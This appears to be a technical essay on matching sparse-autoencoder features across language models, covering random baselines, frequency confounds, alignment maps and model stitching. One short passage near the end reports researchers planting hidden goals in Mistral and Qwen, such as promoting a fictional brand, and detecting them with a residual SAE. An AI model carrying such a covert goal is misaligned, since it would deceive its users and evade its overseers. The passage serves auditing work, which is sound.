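The latents themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

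$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log p_w$$

Here $p_w$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $w$ in the passages that activate it most. A latent that fires on a single token has zero entropy. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In the untrained models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, because most latents responded to one or a few tokens.

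Heap and colleagues offer a possible explanation but don't settle whether it is correct. Suppose the input vector is already a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$, where $z$ contains the features' strengths and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not $z$, so an SAE can still recover the strengths.

If two untrained models read the same text, $z$ can be the same in both, so their latents for "the" or "Monday" should correlate strongly even though neither model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues did not match latents across models, so this remains a prediction. But single-token latents also matched best between Pythia and Mamba. Wang and colleagues' random baseline does not show whether training the models is responsible, because it used random SAEs on a trained model. Testing this would require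 trained SAEs on a random model.

Heap and colleagues say that these results do not show that SAEs find nothing in trained models beyond what they find in random ones. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers consider the results valid but think the labelling procedure may also account for some of the similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that a score based on labels mixes the quality of the label with the interpretability of the latent.

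#### A trained model against a random one

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a control closer to the one needed for matching. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and on a copy with random weights except for the original embeddings. The two sets of SAEs reconstructed their models' activations about equally well, with average explained variances of 0.75 and 0.71. Lan and colleagues matched the latents by activation correlation on 40,000 tokens, then compared how the matched latents' directions were arranged in the two models.

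The arrangements had very little in common, and only about 1% of the pairs passed the study's filters. Lan and colleagues conclude that the similarity they find between trained models comes from what the models compute and not merely from the sparsity of text.

Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs for this control. With such SAEs, only 2 to 4% of pairs survived even when both language models were trained, which makes the 1% less striking. Typically about 20% of pairs survived in their main experiments, but those used published SAEs that had seen far more training text.

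The filters also make the result harder to interpret. They first remove pairs that respond most to punctuation, spaces or padding, which could plausibly match between a trained and a random model. They then keep only pairs that share at least one of their five strongest tokens, which favours latents that respond to a particular word.

Lan and colleagues report how similarly the latents were arranged in this control, but not how strongly they correlated. Elsewhere in the study, pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 can have an arrangement score of only 0.03, so the trained and random models may still have had many strongly correlated latents.

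A more direct control is to train an SAE on an untrained copy of model Y and search its latents for matches to those of model X. If a latent's best match has a correlation of 0.90 in the trained model and 0.88 in the untrained one, the match is no evidence that model Y learned the feature. Matching two untrained models would show how much agreement comes from the text and the tokenizer alone.

### What the autoencoder contributes

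An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features behind them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues showed this with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. The most common features appeared in one vector out of 16, and the rarest in one out of 300,000. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

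Four SAEs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) each reached an explained variance of about 0.71. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Reconstruction hides the problem because an SAE's reconstruction improves little when it learns the rarer features. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%.

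Autoencoders can miss most features even when all the features are equally common. Korznikov and colleagues tested this case, counting a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while the other three autoencoders recovered almost none despite an explained variance of about 0.67. BatchTopK recovered just 3 of the 3,200.

If real SAEs behave like this, matching mostly compares frequent features and could miss differences in the rare ones, as Wang and colleagues warned.

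#### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality depend on learning the right latents in a real model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent keeps a random direction throughout training.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each latent's direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
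- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so training can adjust only each latent's threshold and its direction in the decoder.

For the BatchTopK design, averaged over three seeds, the scores were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
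| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a property such as a text's language or sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. Labels predicted activation with 90% accuracy for the fully trained SAE and about 87% for the soft-frozen one.

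Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. Their summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test, the frozen decoder for concept detection and the soft-frozen one for editing. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds each, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good.

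The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it may seem. If a latent starts in a random direction $u$, perpendicular to a feature's direction $f$, it can move to $0.8u + 0.6f$. This still has a cosine of 0.8 with $u$ but has a cosine of 0.6 with $f$, whereas a typical random direction in this space has a cosine of only about 0.02 with $f$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the permitted region almost never includes a given feature's exact direction, but a latent may be useful without matching it exactly.

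In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin suggests another reason for the small gaps. The paper audits SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, and finds that two of its measures are unreliable and that the others are noisier and worse at separating good SAEs from bad ones than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues took their concept-detection and editing tests from this suite. Tests that separate SAEs poorly would make good and bad ones look alike, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' criticism of the measures but weakens any conclusion about SAEs themselves. They describe their results as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs.

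Good labels for two features do not confirm that the features match. The study did not compare models, so we don't know how well its restricted SAEs would match each other. The frozen-encoder SAE would be the most useful one to test, because matching compares activations and both decoder baselines can still freely learn when their latents should fire.

#### Agreement built into the method

In some shared dictionaries, the autoencoder creates correlation directly. Ognev and colleagues point out that if several models jointly determine which latents may fire at each position, their latents fire together by construction. The formula for "bank" then gives a correlation of 0.8 when the standard deviation of the strengths is half their mean, even if the strengths are unrelated across models.

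In one set of experiments, SPARC had higher correlations than a later method when the models voted jointly on which latents to use, but lower correlations when each model chose its latents alone. Correlations between models in a shared dictionary therefore mean more when each model has selected its latents independently.

### Frequent words align better

A word's frequency also affects how similarly two models represent it. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, ran common English words through language models and text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They sorted the words by frequency, took overlapping groups of 500, and measured how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models.

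Agreement was higher for more frequent words and fell roughly linearly with $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency. The error in a statistical estimate usually scales this way, so a word that is four times rarer would have about twice the error. Bangachev and colleagues infer that models represent rare words more noisily because they have seen fewer examples. The trend persisted among words that form a single token in every model, and among nouns, verbs and adjectives taken separately.

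This experiment compared whole vectors for isolated words, so it does not directly show how latents behave. But if the same noise affects latents, latents for rare things will match poorly even when both models have the feature. A low correlation for a rare latent could then have at least three causes: the models differ, they represent the same thing noisily, or an SAE failed to learn the feature.

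#### A test of independence

Bangachev and colleagues also tested whether the latents of different models are statistically independent. They used COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on each model's vectors. They paired the latents one to one across models to maximise the total similarity of their activations. For comparison, they shuffled the items of one model and repeated the pairing. The total similarity without shuffling exceeded the shuffled average by thousands of standard deviations.

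This firmly rejects independence, but it does not measure how well the latents match. Shuffled scores vary very little because they average over so many latents and items, so even a modest real similarity can be thousands of standard deviations from their mean.

The shuffle also breaks the link between the two models' inputs, so two models that only detect the word "dog" in the same captions would easily pass the test. Shared wording cannot explain a match between an image model and a text model, because only the text model receives the caption. Such a match can still reflect a broad topic that the photograph and its caption share.

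### How to control for the text

No single correction removes every confound, but researchers can combine several. The four below can all use the same SAEs, so they take much less compute than training new ones.

#### 1. Subtract each token's average

The first step is to remove what the token alone predicts. For each latent, calculate its average activation on every token type (all the occurrences of "bank", for example) and subtract that average at each occurrence. Then correlate what is left. The numerator of the correlation becomes

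$$S_{xy} - \sum_w \frac{S_x^{(w)} S_y^{(w)}}{N_w}$$

where $N_w$ is the number of times token $w$ occurs, and $S_x^{(w)}$ and $S_y^{(w)}$ are the latents' total activations on it. The two terms in the denominator change in the same way.

For the "bank" latents, $S_{xy}$ is 600 and both totals are 250, so the numerator is 600 − 250 × 250/100, or −25. Each latent's squared deviations add up to 650 − 625, or 25. The correlation drops from 0.92 to −1, which correctly shows that the latents respond to context in opposite ways.

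Pearson correlation already subtracts a latent's overall average, which does not have this effect. Bangachev and colleagues subtracted the average over their whole dataset, which made the models' vectors more similar.

It is safer to leave out rare tokens, say those with fewer than 20 occurrences. If a token occurs only once, each latent's activation on it equals that latent's average for the token, so the token contributes nothing to the correlation. If it occurs twice, each latent's two deviations from its average are equal and opposite, so any pair of latents agrees or disagrees perfectly on that token. When the models have different tokenizers, the averages can be taken over aligned windows with the same text.

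The correction also removes real matches. If two latents each fire with the same strength on every "Monday", the correction leaves no variation to correlate, although both represent the word. Reporting the correlation before and after the correction would show which pairs depend on the token.

Subtracting the average at each position controls for position in the same way, and subtracting each document's average controls for topic. In the Paris example, both latents are constant within each travel passage, so subtracting the passage averages leaves nothing that could distinguish them.

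#### 2. Repeat the matching on a different corpus

The second corpus should be a different kind of text from the first. More travel articles would preserve the link between Paris and France, while news reports would weaken it. The researcher should recompute the correlations of the original pairs on the second corpus, then repeat the search there to see whether each latent still has the same partner.

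Lan and colleagues repeated their comparison of two Pythia models on RedPajama and OpenWebText and got similar results. This is reassuring, but both collections consist largely of web pages, so the test was not demanding. They also compared overall scores, which can stay the same even if many individual pairs change.

A correct match can have a lower correlation on the second corpus because the feature may be rarer there, leaving too few firings to estimate the correlation well or giving noise more influence on it. If correlations between two SAEs of the same model fall just as much, differences between the models are probably not the reason.

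#### 3. Use minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one respect. Here is how the Paris and France latents might respond at the full stop of three sentences:

| Sentence | Latent in model X | Latent in model Y |
|---|---|---|
| She flew to Paris in May. | 3 | 3 |
| She flew to Lyon in May. | 0 | 3 |
| She flew to Rome in May. | 0 | 0 |

Replacing Paris with Rome changes both latents, so it does not distinguish them. Replacing Paris with Lyon does, because it changes only the latent in model X. Travel articles about Paris contain many contrasts like Paris and Rome but few like Paris and Lyon.

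Reading the activations at the full stop instead of the city's name has the advantage that the token is the same in all three sentences. The names should also have the same number of tokens, so that the full stop is at the same position in each sentence. Reading at the full stop works only for latents that stay active after the name. For other latents, the researcher can vary the wording, for example by writing "the French capital" instead of "Paris".

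With many minimal pairs, a researcher can correlate the changes in activation instead of the activations themselves, which largely cancels out whatever the two sentences in a pair share. But someone has to think of the right contrast first, so minimal pairs are better for checking an important match than for screening thousands.

#### 4. Report rare and frequent latents separately

A single average hides how differently rare and frequent latents behave.

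Suppose that in every pair of models, frequent latents have an average correlation of 0.8 and rare ones 0.3. The overall average would be 0.65 in a study where 70% of the latents are frequent and 0.45 in one where 30% are, although the models are equally similar in both. Dividing the latents into bands by how often they fire would avoid this. For each band, the study could report the median correlation with its chance level, along with the medians for two SAEs of the same model and for an untrained model.

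## What does an alignment map between two models add, and what can it invent?

Matching by correlation compares existing units, such as neurons or SAE latents. It can miss a feature that both models have if one model spreads it over hundreds of neurons or its SAE never learned a latent for it. An alignment map avoids this problem. It is a function, usually linear, that estimates one model's activation vector from the other's, so a researcher can take a direction from one model and look for it in the other without a second SAE. But a map good enough to predict most of a model's activity also predicts its activity along directions that mean nothing.

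### Fitting a map

Suppose both models have read the same $N$ positions. Let $X$ hold the first model's activations, one row per position, and $Y$ the second model's, with each column's average subtracted. The most restricted map is a rotation (or reflection), and the orthogonal Procrustes method finds the one that brings $X$ closest to $Y$:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert XR - Y \rVert_F^2 = UV^\top, \qquad \text{where } X^\top Y = U \Sigma V^\top$$

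The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The factorisation on the right, the singular value decomposition, writes a matrix as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. Procrustes keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch. For models A and C in the first section, it gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.71 \\ -0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns A's vector for the French noun, (3, 0), into C's (2.12, 2.12).

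A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, and in this form it needs two models of the same width. Ridge regression has neither restriction:

$$P = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $P$ small, and setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary least squares. An affine map, $h \mapsto hP + b$, adds an offset $b$, so it also works on activations with nonzero means.

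A good fit is weaker evidence that two models are similar when the map is more flexible. If a rotation fits well, the distances and angles between activations are the same in both models. If only a general linear map fits well, the second model's activations can still be computed from the first's, but the map may stretch some directions a hundredfold and shrink others almost to zero.

### Carrying a latent or a whole SAE across

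An SAE latent has a decoder direction for writing and an encoder direction for reading, and transferring them to another model requires maps that run in opposite directions. Suppose model Y is a copy of model X with every activation doubled. The decoder direction must double, because adding "French" at the same relative strength takes a vector twice as long in Y. The encoder weights must halve, because they multiply numbers twice as large. If the map between the models is a rotation, the same matrix works for both the decoder and the encoder, because a rotation's inverse is its transpose.

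Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, carry over a whole SAE in this way. They fit one affine map from a small model up to a large one, $(P_\uparrow, b_\uparrow)$, and another back down, $(P_\downarrow, b_\downarrow)$. An activation from the large model goes down into the small model's space, through the small model's SAE, and back up. Because both maps are affine, the whole route is equivalent to a new SAE for the large model:

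$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \quad b_e' = b_\downarrow W_e + b_e, \quad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow, \quad b_d' = b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow$$

Here $W_e$ and $b_e$ are the encoder's weights and offset, and $W_d$ and $b_d$ are the decoder's. Mapping a single direction, such as a steering vector, requires only $P_\uparrow$, because the direction is a difference between activations and the offset cancels.

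Moving an SAE between models with an alignment map preserves each latent's index, so there is no need to search for matching latents, and correlations aren't inflated by picking the best of many candidates. But the map is fitted to make the two models agree, which also inflates the correlations.

### Too few positions

Each column of $P$ has as many free parameters as $X$ has dimensions, and each position supplies one equation. If there are no more positions than dimensions, an unpenalised map can therefore fit any $Y$ exactly, including random numbers. This applies to a map fitted to 800 averaged sentences from a model with 3,584 dimensions.

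More data reduces the problem gradually. If the two models have nothing in common, the positions are independent and the activations follow a bell curve, least squares will appear to explain a share of about $d/N$ of the variance on the text used for fitting. On new text, the expected figure is $-d/(N-d-1)$. For 2,048 dimensions:

| Positions | Explained variance on the fitted text | On new text |
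|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.00 | far below zero |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 20,480 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 204,800 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

As with correlations, tokens from one document count for less than independent ones, and the new text should come from different documents.

Rotations also overfit, though less. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a few hundred random vectors of equal length are nearly at right angles to one another, so a rotation can map one such set almost exactly onto another.

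The choice of score also matters. Some researchers report the cosine between the predicted and real vectors without first subtracting the average activation. If that average accounts for three quarters of a typical vector's squared length, predicting it for every input gives a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87, but an explained variance of zero.

### Random directions map well too

A map that doesn't overfit can still be a poor test of shared features. Ognev and colleagues fitted ridge maps between the raw residual streams of their four models, using 1.7 million positions. Overfitting is negligible with that much data, and the maps explained an average of 61% of the target model's variance on held-out text.

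Now take any direction $u$ in the target model. Let $y$ be the projection of the model's real activation onto $u$, and $\hat y$ the projection of the map's prediction. In least squares, the error $y - \hat y$ is uncorrelated with $\hat y$, so the covariance of $y$ and $\hat y$ equals the variance of $\hat y$. Their correlation is then

$$\operatorname{corr}(y, \hat y) = \frac{\operatorname{var}(\hat y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(y)\operatorname{var}(\hat y)}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{var}(\hat y)}{\operatorname{var}(y)}} = \sqrt{v_u}$$

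where $v_u$ is the share of variance that the map explains along $u$. For a direction chosen at random, $v_u$ is typically close to the share for the whole space. If that is 0.61, the correlation is about $\sqrt{0.61}$, or 0.78.

This 0.78 is calculated from the 0.61, and Ognev and colleagues do not report it. A ridge penalty and a very uneven spread of variance would both shift it somewhat. But it is slightly above the median of 0.77 that they found between two SAEs of the same model, and far above the 0.45 between SAEs of different models. A researcher who mapped a latent from one model into another and found a correlation of 0.78 might therefore think it was an excellent match, even though an arbitrary mixture of French, commas and chess would give about the same correlation.

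The raw dimensions of the residual stream show how much an alignment map raises the baseline correlation. Ognev and colleagues found a median best match of 0.14 between individual dimensions. A typical dimension predicted from all of the other model's dimensions at once should reach about 0.78. The models share the same information in both comparisons, but the map can combine information spread across many dimensions.

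A high correlation after mapping shows only that the direction is linearly predictable. It is evidence of more than that if the map predicts the latent better than it predicts random directions on the same held-out text. If random directions typically reach 0.80, a latent at 0.80 is unremarkable, while one at 0.95 is predicted much better than a typical direction.

Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and drawing random directions uniformly doesn't account for this. Differences between randomly chosen activation vectors, or random mixtures of SAE latents, resemble real features more closely and make a harder test.

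The control also needs the same threshold as the latent, because the 0.78 figure is for raw projections and an SAE latent is inactive on most tokens. If two normally distributed projections correlate at 0.78, and each counts as active only on its top 1% of tokens, they share about a third of their active tokens and their on/off correlation is only about 0.34. A latent with a correlation of 0.5 could therefore be well below the raw control but well above the thresholded control.

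### A rotation between nine Pythia models

An experiment by an independent researcher shows how much can depend on these controls. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70M, a model with 512 numbers per token, trained from different random seeds. McCann trained SAEs on the residual stream of each copy, applied the SAE from the first copy to the others, and repeated this after a Procrustes rotation. The ranges below cover seven places in the network:

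| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of the first copy's SAE on another copy | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Mean correlation of each latent's activations in the two copies | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

McCann also compared the decoder directions of separately trained SAEs, without any rotation. At intermediate layers, the average latent had a counterpart in the other copy's SAE with a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the copies learn the same features in internal spaces that differ by a random rotation, which one matrix multiplication undoes.

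The failure before rotation is expected if the residual stream has no privileged basis. An SAE that reads the wrong directions produces a vector unrelated to its input. If that output varies as much as the input, the squared error is twice the input's variance, so the explained variance is 1 − 2 = −1.

#### What the recovery shows

One of McCann's own baselines undercuts the recovery after rotation as evidence of shared features. Before testing Pythia, McCann ran the experiment on a toy transformer with 64 numbers per token, trained to check whether brackets match. Rotation restored the explained variance to between 0.976 and 0.990. McCann also gave the toy model's SAEs random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. These vectors contain no features, yet the SAEs reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98.

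McCann uses the baseline to show how badly transfer fails without a rotation, but it is just as relevant to interpreting the success with one. Covariance determines the directions along which activations vary most, and an SAE that has learned to reconstruct vectors along those directions can also reconstruct noise there. A rotation that aligns the two copies' main directions of variation could therefore restore nearly all of the score, whether or not the features match. Running the same baseline on Pythia would show whether this holds outside the toy model.

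Explained variance also doesn't measure whether the two copies' activations match on the same token. It compares the SAE's output only with the rotated vector the SAE received, so once the rotation is fixed, shuffling the second copy's activations across tokens wouldn't change the score.

The correlation of individual latents does depend on the tokens, so it is the better test. Noise would score zero, and the rotated activations score 0.25 to 0.44, so the rotation recovers some real agreement. Depending on the place in the network, 15% to 51% of latents reach a correlation above 0.5. McCann attributes the shortfall to a small residual that a rotation cannot capture, but the residual does not look small. Wang and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.725 between Pythia-160M models with different seeds, even though they used separately trained SAEs, which add disagreement. They also searched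 every layer for the best partner, so the results are not strictly comparable.

Without a control for random directions, it is also unclear how much of the 0.25 to 0.44 is specific to the latents. A typical direction that a map predicts at 0.78 would fall in the same range if it were thresholded to be active on 1% of tokens. The small amount of text is another weakness. McCann both trained and evaluated the Pythia SAEs on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, which is 16 tokens per latent for the SAEs in the latent test.

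#### Why the decoder cosines are hard to believe

The cosines near 0.9 conflict with the random rotation. McCann measured how far each fitted rotation is from leaving the space unchanged:

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\operatorname{tr}(R)$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}(R)$, divided by $d$, is the average cosine between an axis and its rotated version. For a random rotation the trace is close to zero, so the distance in 512 dimensions should be about $\sqrt{1024}$, or 32. The distances for McCann's rotations average 31.99, and the rotations' eigenvalues are also distributed like those of a random rotation.

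If the copies' internal spaces are unrelated in this way, directions from two copies should look like random vectors to each other. Among 16,384 random vectors in 512 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.17 with it, and among 4,096, about 0.16. If latents with a cosine of 0.9 were the same features, the rotation that carries one set onto the other would be close to the identity, at a distance of about $\sqrt{2 \times 512 \times 0.1}$, or 10, instead of 32.

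A cosine of 0.9 would also be remarkable between two SAEs trained on the same model. In Paulo and Belrose's pairs of such SAEs, most latents had no counterpart with a cosine above 0.7. In EleutherAI's earlier analysis of one such pair, the average cosine was 0.72 for latents on which encoder and decoder matching agreed, and 0.33 for the rest.

Shared starting weights would explain the contradiction. If a program resets its random seed before training each SAE, latent 4,071 starts with the same direction in all of them. If training then moves each latent only slightly, to a cosine of 0.95 with its starting direction, latents with the same number in two SAEs for unrelated spaces would have a cosine of about 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90. Latents could plausibly move this little after training on so little text, and Korznikov and colleagues showed that SAEs can reconstruct well while staying close to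 their random starting directions.

McCann's paper does not report whether the SAEs shared starting weights, so this remains a hypothesis, though it would be simple to test. If it is correct, matched latents would mostly have the same index in both SAEs, and the high cosines would vanish when each SAE started from a different seed.

In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says that claims of universality rest on decoder cosine, citing Bricken and colleagues and Lan and colleagues among others. Both groups paired latents by their activations, which do not change when either model is rotated. The experiment is therefore a good argument against comparing raw directions across models, but it does not weaken the results from activation correlation.

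The post also proposes a test for larger models, in which the rotation account fails if an SAE reconstructs another model's activations no better after rotation than before. Almost any pair of models would pass, because aligning the main directions of variation is enough to improve reconstruction. A much stricter test would compare the correlations of individual latents with those of random directions.

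### Stitching two models together

Another test of a map is whether the second model can use its output. In model stitching, the first layers of one model process the text, the map translates their activations, and the later layers of the second model finish the prediction. Chen and colleagues did this for three pairs of models, with both models in each pair from the same family. They chose the layers using SVCCA, which measures the overall similarity of two layers.

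They fit the maps up and down together, $T_\uparrow$ and $T_\downarrow$, by minimising

$$\lVert T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B \rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\downarrow T_\uparrow (h_A) - h_A \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\uparrow T_\downarrow (h_B) - h_B \rVert^2$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the small and large model's activations on the same token, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly each map must undo the other. The table gives the average loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better:

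| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The best result comes from GPT-2, where the second half of the medium model predicts almost exactly as well as the small model when given the small model's translated activations. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the receiving layers can use the information only if it is where they normally read it. In the other two families, every stitched model does worse than either original. Chen and colleagues interpret the results as support for weak universality, with a gap between the models that a linear map cannot close.

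The round-trip results look even better, but they are weaker evidence. Going from Gemma 2B to 9B and back raises the loss only from 2.52 to 2.53. The larger model's space has more dimensions, so a map can store the small model's vector there intact and retrieve it, even in directions that the large model never uses. The terms with $\alpha$ train it to do this. Going from 9B to 2B and back raises the loss more, from 2.36 to 2.66, because the 2B model's 2,304 dimensions cannot hold everything in the 9B model's 3,584.

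The same limit applies to an SAE transferred from Gemma 2B to 9B. It can read and write only within a 2,304-dimensional part of the larger model's activation space, and it leaves 21 to 42% of the variance unexplained. Chen and colleagues therefore use such SAEs as a starting point for further training. For a Pythia-160M SAE with 32,768 latents, starting from the 70M model's SAE reduced the computation needed to reach about 90% explained variance by 30 to 50%, even after counting the computation used for the map. For small dictionaries, the map took more computation than it saved.

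The saving suggests that many carried latents started near useful positions, and they moved less during training than randomly initialized latents. But a mapped SAE also starts with its directions concentrated where the activations vary most, which could explain some of the saving. A control that starts from random directions passed through the same map would show how much of the benefit comes from the latents themselves.

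A probe trained on Pythia-70M's activations was about as accurate, when applied without retraining to activations mapped down from Pythia-160M, as a probe trained directly on the larger model. A probe is a direction, so transferring it only requires that one model's activations be linearly predictable from the other's. Transferring a steering vector is a harder test, because the vector must change what the receiving model writes. Most vectors that switch the language of Gemma's answers either transferred almost completely or failed almost completely, depending on the language.

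### Labels from an atlas

Chen and colleagues paired models trained on the same data, but reusing labels would save the most work between models from different developers. Two methods are designed for that case, and both use a labelled dictionary as a reference for models that nobody has studied yet.

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) start from a labelled SAE for Gemma 2 2B and look for its concepts among the MLP neurons of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They run both models on a million short sequences and keep each unit's highest activation in each sequence, so they don't have to align tokens. They use half of the sequences to compute a matrix $T$ with a row for each Llama neuron and a column for each Gemma latent. They compute $T$ in five ways, including Procrustes and plain correlation, which gives the same kind of table that activation matching uses.

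To find a concept, they build a query $q$ with a 1 for each relevant latent and a 0 elsewhere, then score every neuron by the cosine between its row of $T$ and $q$. For a latent labelled "Chess-related terminology and figures", the best-matching neuron in the base model responds most to commentary on a chess game. The best match in the instruction-tuned model responds most to a passage about a chess program and its memory settings. For a query about dreams, the top passage was about dreams in the base model, a hallucination caused by tiredness in the second model, and falling asleep on a plane in the third.

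These neurons are clearly related to the concepts, but copying the labels would often be a mistake. Like the best-match rule, the search always returns a result, even when the match is poor. Keeping only the highest activation per sequence can also make different features look alike, because a latent for "knight" and a neuron for "bishop" both get high values whenever the two words occur in the same sequence.

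Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one dictionary of 65,536 latents on four models together. To attach a fifth model, they freeze the dictionary and fit only a linear decoder $D$:

$$\hat h_{\text{new}}(x) = D\, z(x)$$

The latent activations $z(x)$ come from the four original models' activations on text $x$. The new model supplies only the vectors to be predicted, so an active latent shows that the original models represent something in the text, but it doesn't show that the new model does.

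The decoder explained 41% of the variance in Mistral and 27% in Qwen when they were added late, compared with 65% and 47% when they belonged to the original group. Adding them late therefore accounts for only 24 points of the unexplained variance in Mistral and 20 in Qwen, and the rest comes from the dictionary's own limits. By the square-root rule, the decoder would still predict a random direction in the late-added Mistral with a correlation of about 0.64.

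Every latent gets a decoder vector for the new model, whether or not that model has the feature. For rare latents, the vector can be mostly noise. If a latent fires only ten times, the vector's 4,096 entries for Mistral have to be estimated from those ten positions. Wu and Che treat the vector's length as a sign of how much the new model supports the feature, which is only safe for latents with plenty of data.

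They learned more from what the atlas fails to explain. They planted hidden goals in Mistral and Qwen, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and trained a second SAE on the part of the activations that the decoder missed. In all six runs (three random seeds per model), the second SAE's top-ranked latent corresponded to the planted goal. Here the map only has to remove what the models share, and a spurious match does less harm.

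Ognev and colleagues tried both approaches on their own shared dictionary. They fitted a linear map from a held-out Gemma model into the space of a model already in the dictionary. The Gemma model's latents then had a median correlation of 0.72 with those of the other models, but the reconstruction explained only 69% as much variance as an SAE trained for Gemma. For a Qwen model with a different architecture, the correlation was 0.76 and the explained variance 67%. Fitting only a decoder raised the explained variance to 80% for Gemma and 88% for Qwen. The linear maps gave poor reconstructions despite correlations above 0.7, which is another reason not to judge a map by correlation alone.

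### How a map creates a correspondence

A rotation preserves length, so it maps every direction in one model to a full-length direction in the other. If model X represents chess and model Y does not, the rotation still maps X's chess direction to a direction in Y, and the result gives no sign that it is meaningless. A ridge map is more informative here because it shrinks directions that predict nothing in the other model.

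A ridge map can link distinct features merely because they occur together. Suppose model X represents wine but not France, model Y represents both, and the two topics correlate at 0.5 in the text used for fitting. If all features are scaled to the same variance, the best available prediction of Y's France feature is 0.5 times X's wine feature. The map therefore sends X's wine direction to a mixture of one part wine and half a part France. Used as a steering vector in Y, this mixture would push the model towards France as well as wine, even though Y represents them separately. If X also represented France, the regression would use that feature to predict Y's France feature, and the map would no longer link wine to France. Refitting the map on text where the topics are uncorrelated would reveal the mistake.

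Testing how a mapped direction affects a model's output is only a partial safeguard. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) study maps between a single network and an algorithm it might implement. They show that a fitted map can combine two causally unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output, into what looks like a single working feature.

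Their thought experiment uses an ordinary English model that chooses between "is" and "are" correctly. They add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. It has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose a second direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". A sentence about a man might then have the coordinates (−1, −0.5) and the same sentence about a woman (1, −0.5), and the model would continue both with "is".

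Now suppose a map places the feature halfway between the two axes, along (0.71, 0.71). The usual test replaces the first sentence's value on this feature with the second sentence's. The values are −1.06 and 0.35, so the test adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), to the first sentence's coordinates, which become (0, 0.5). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model writes "are". The experiment seems to show that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, but in this model it does not.

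Sutter and colleagues then trained linear maps on real language models and found such features in two tasks, verb agreement and two-digit addition. These maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations. Earlier work had shown that arbitrary nonlinear maps can make any network appear to implement any algorithm.

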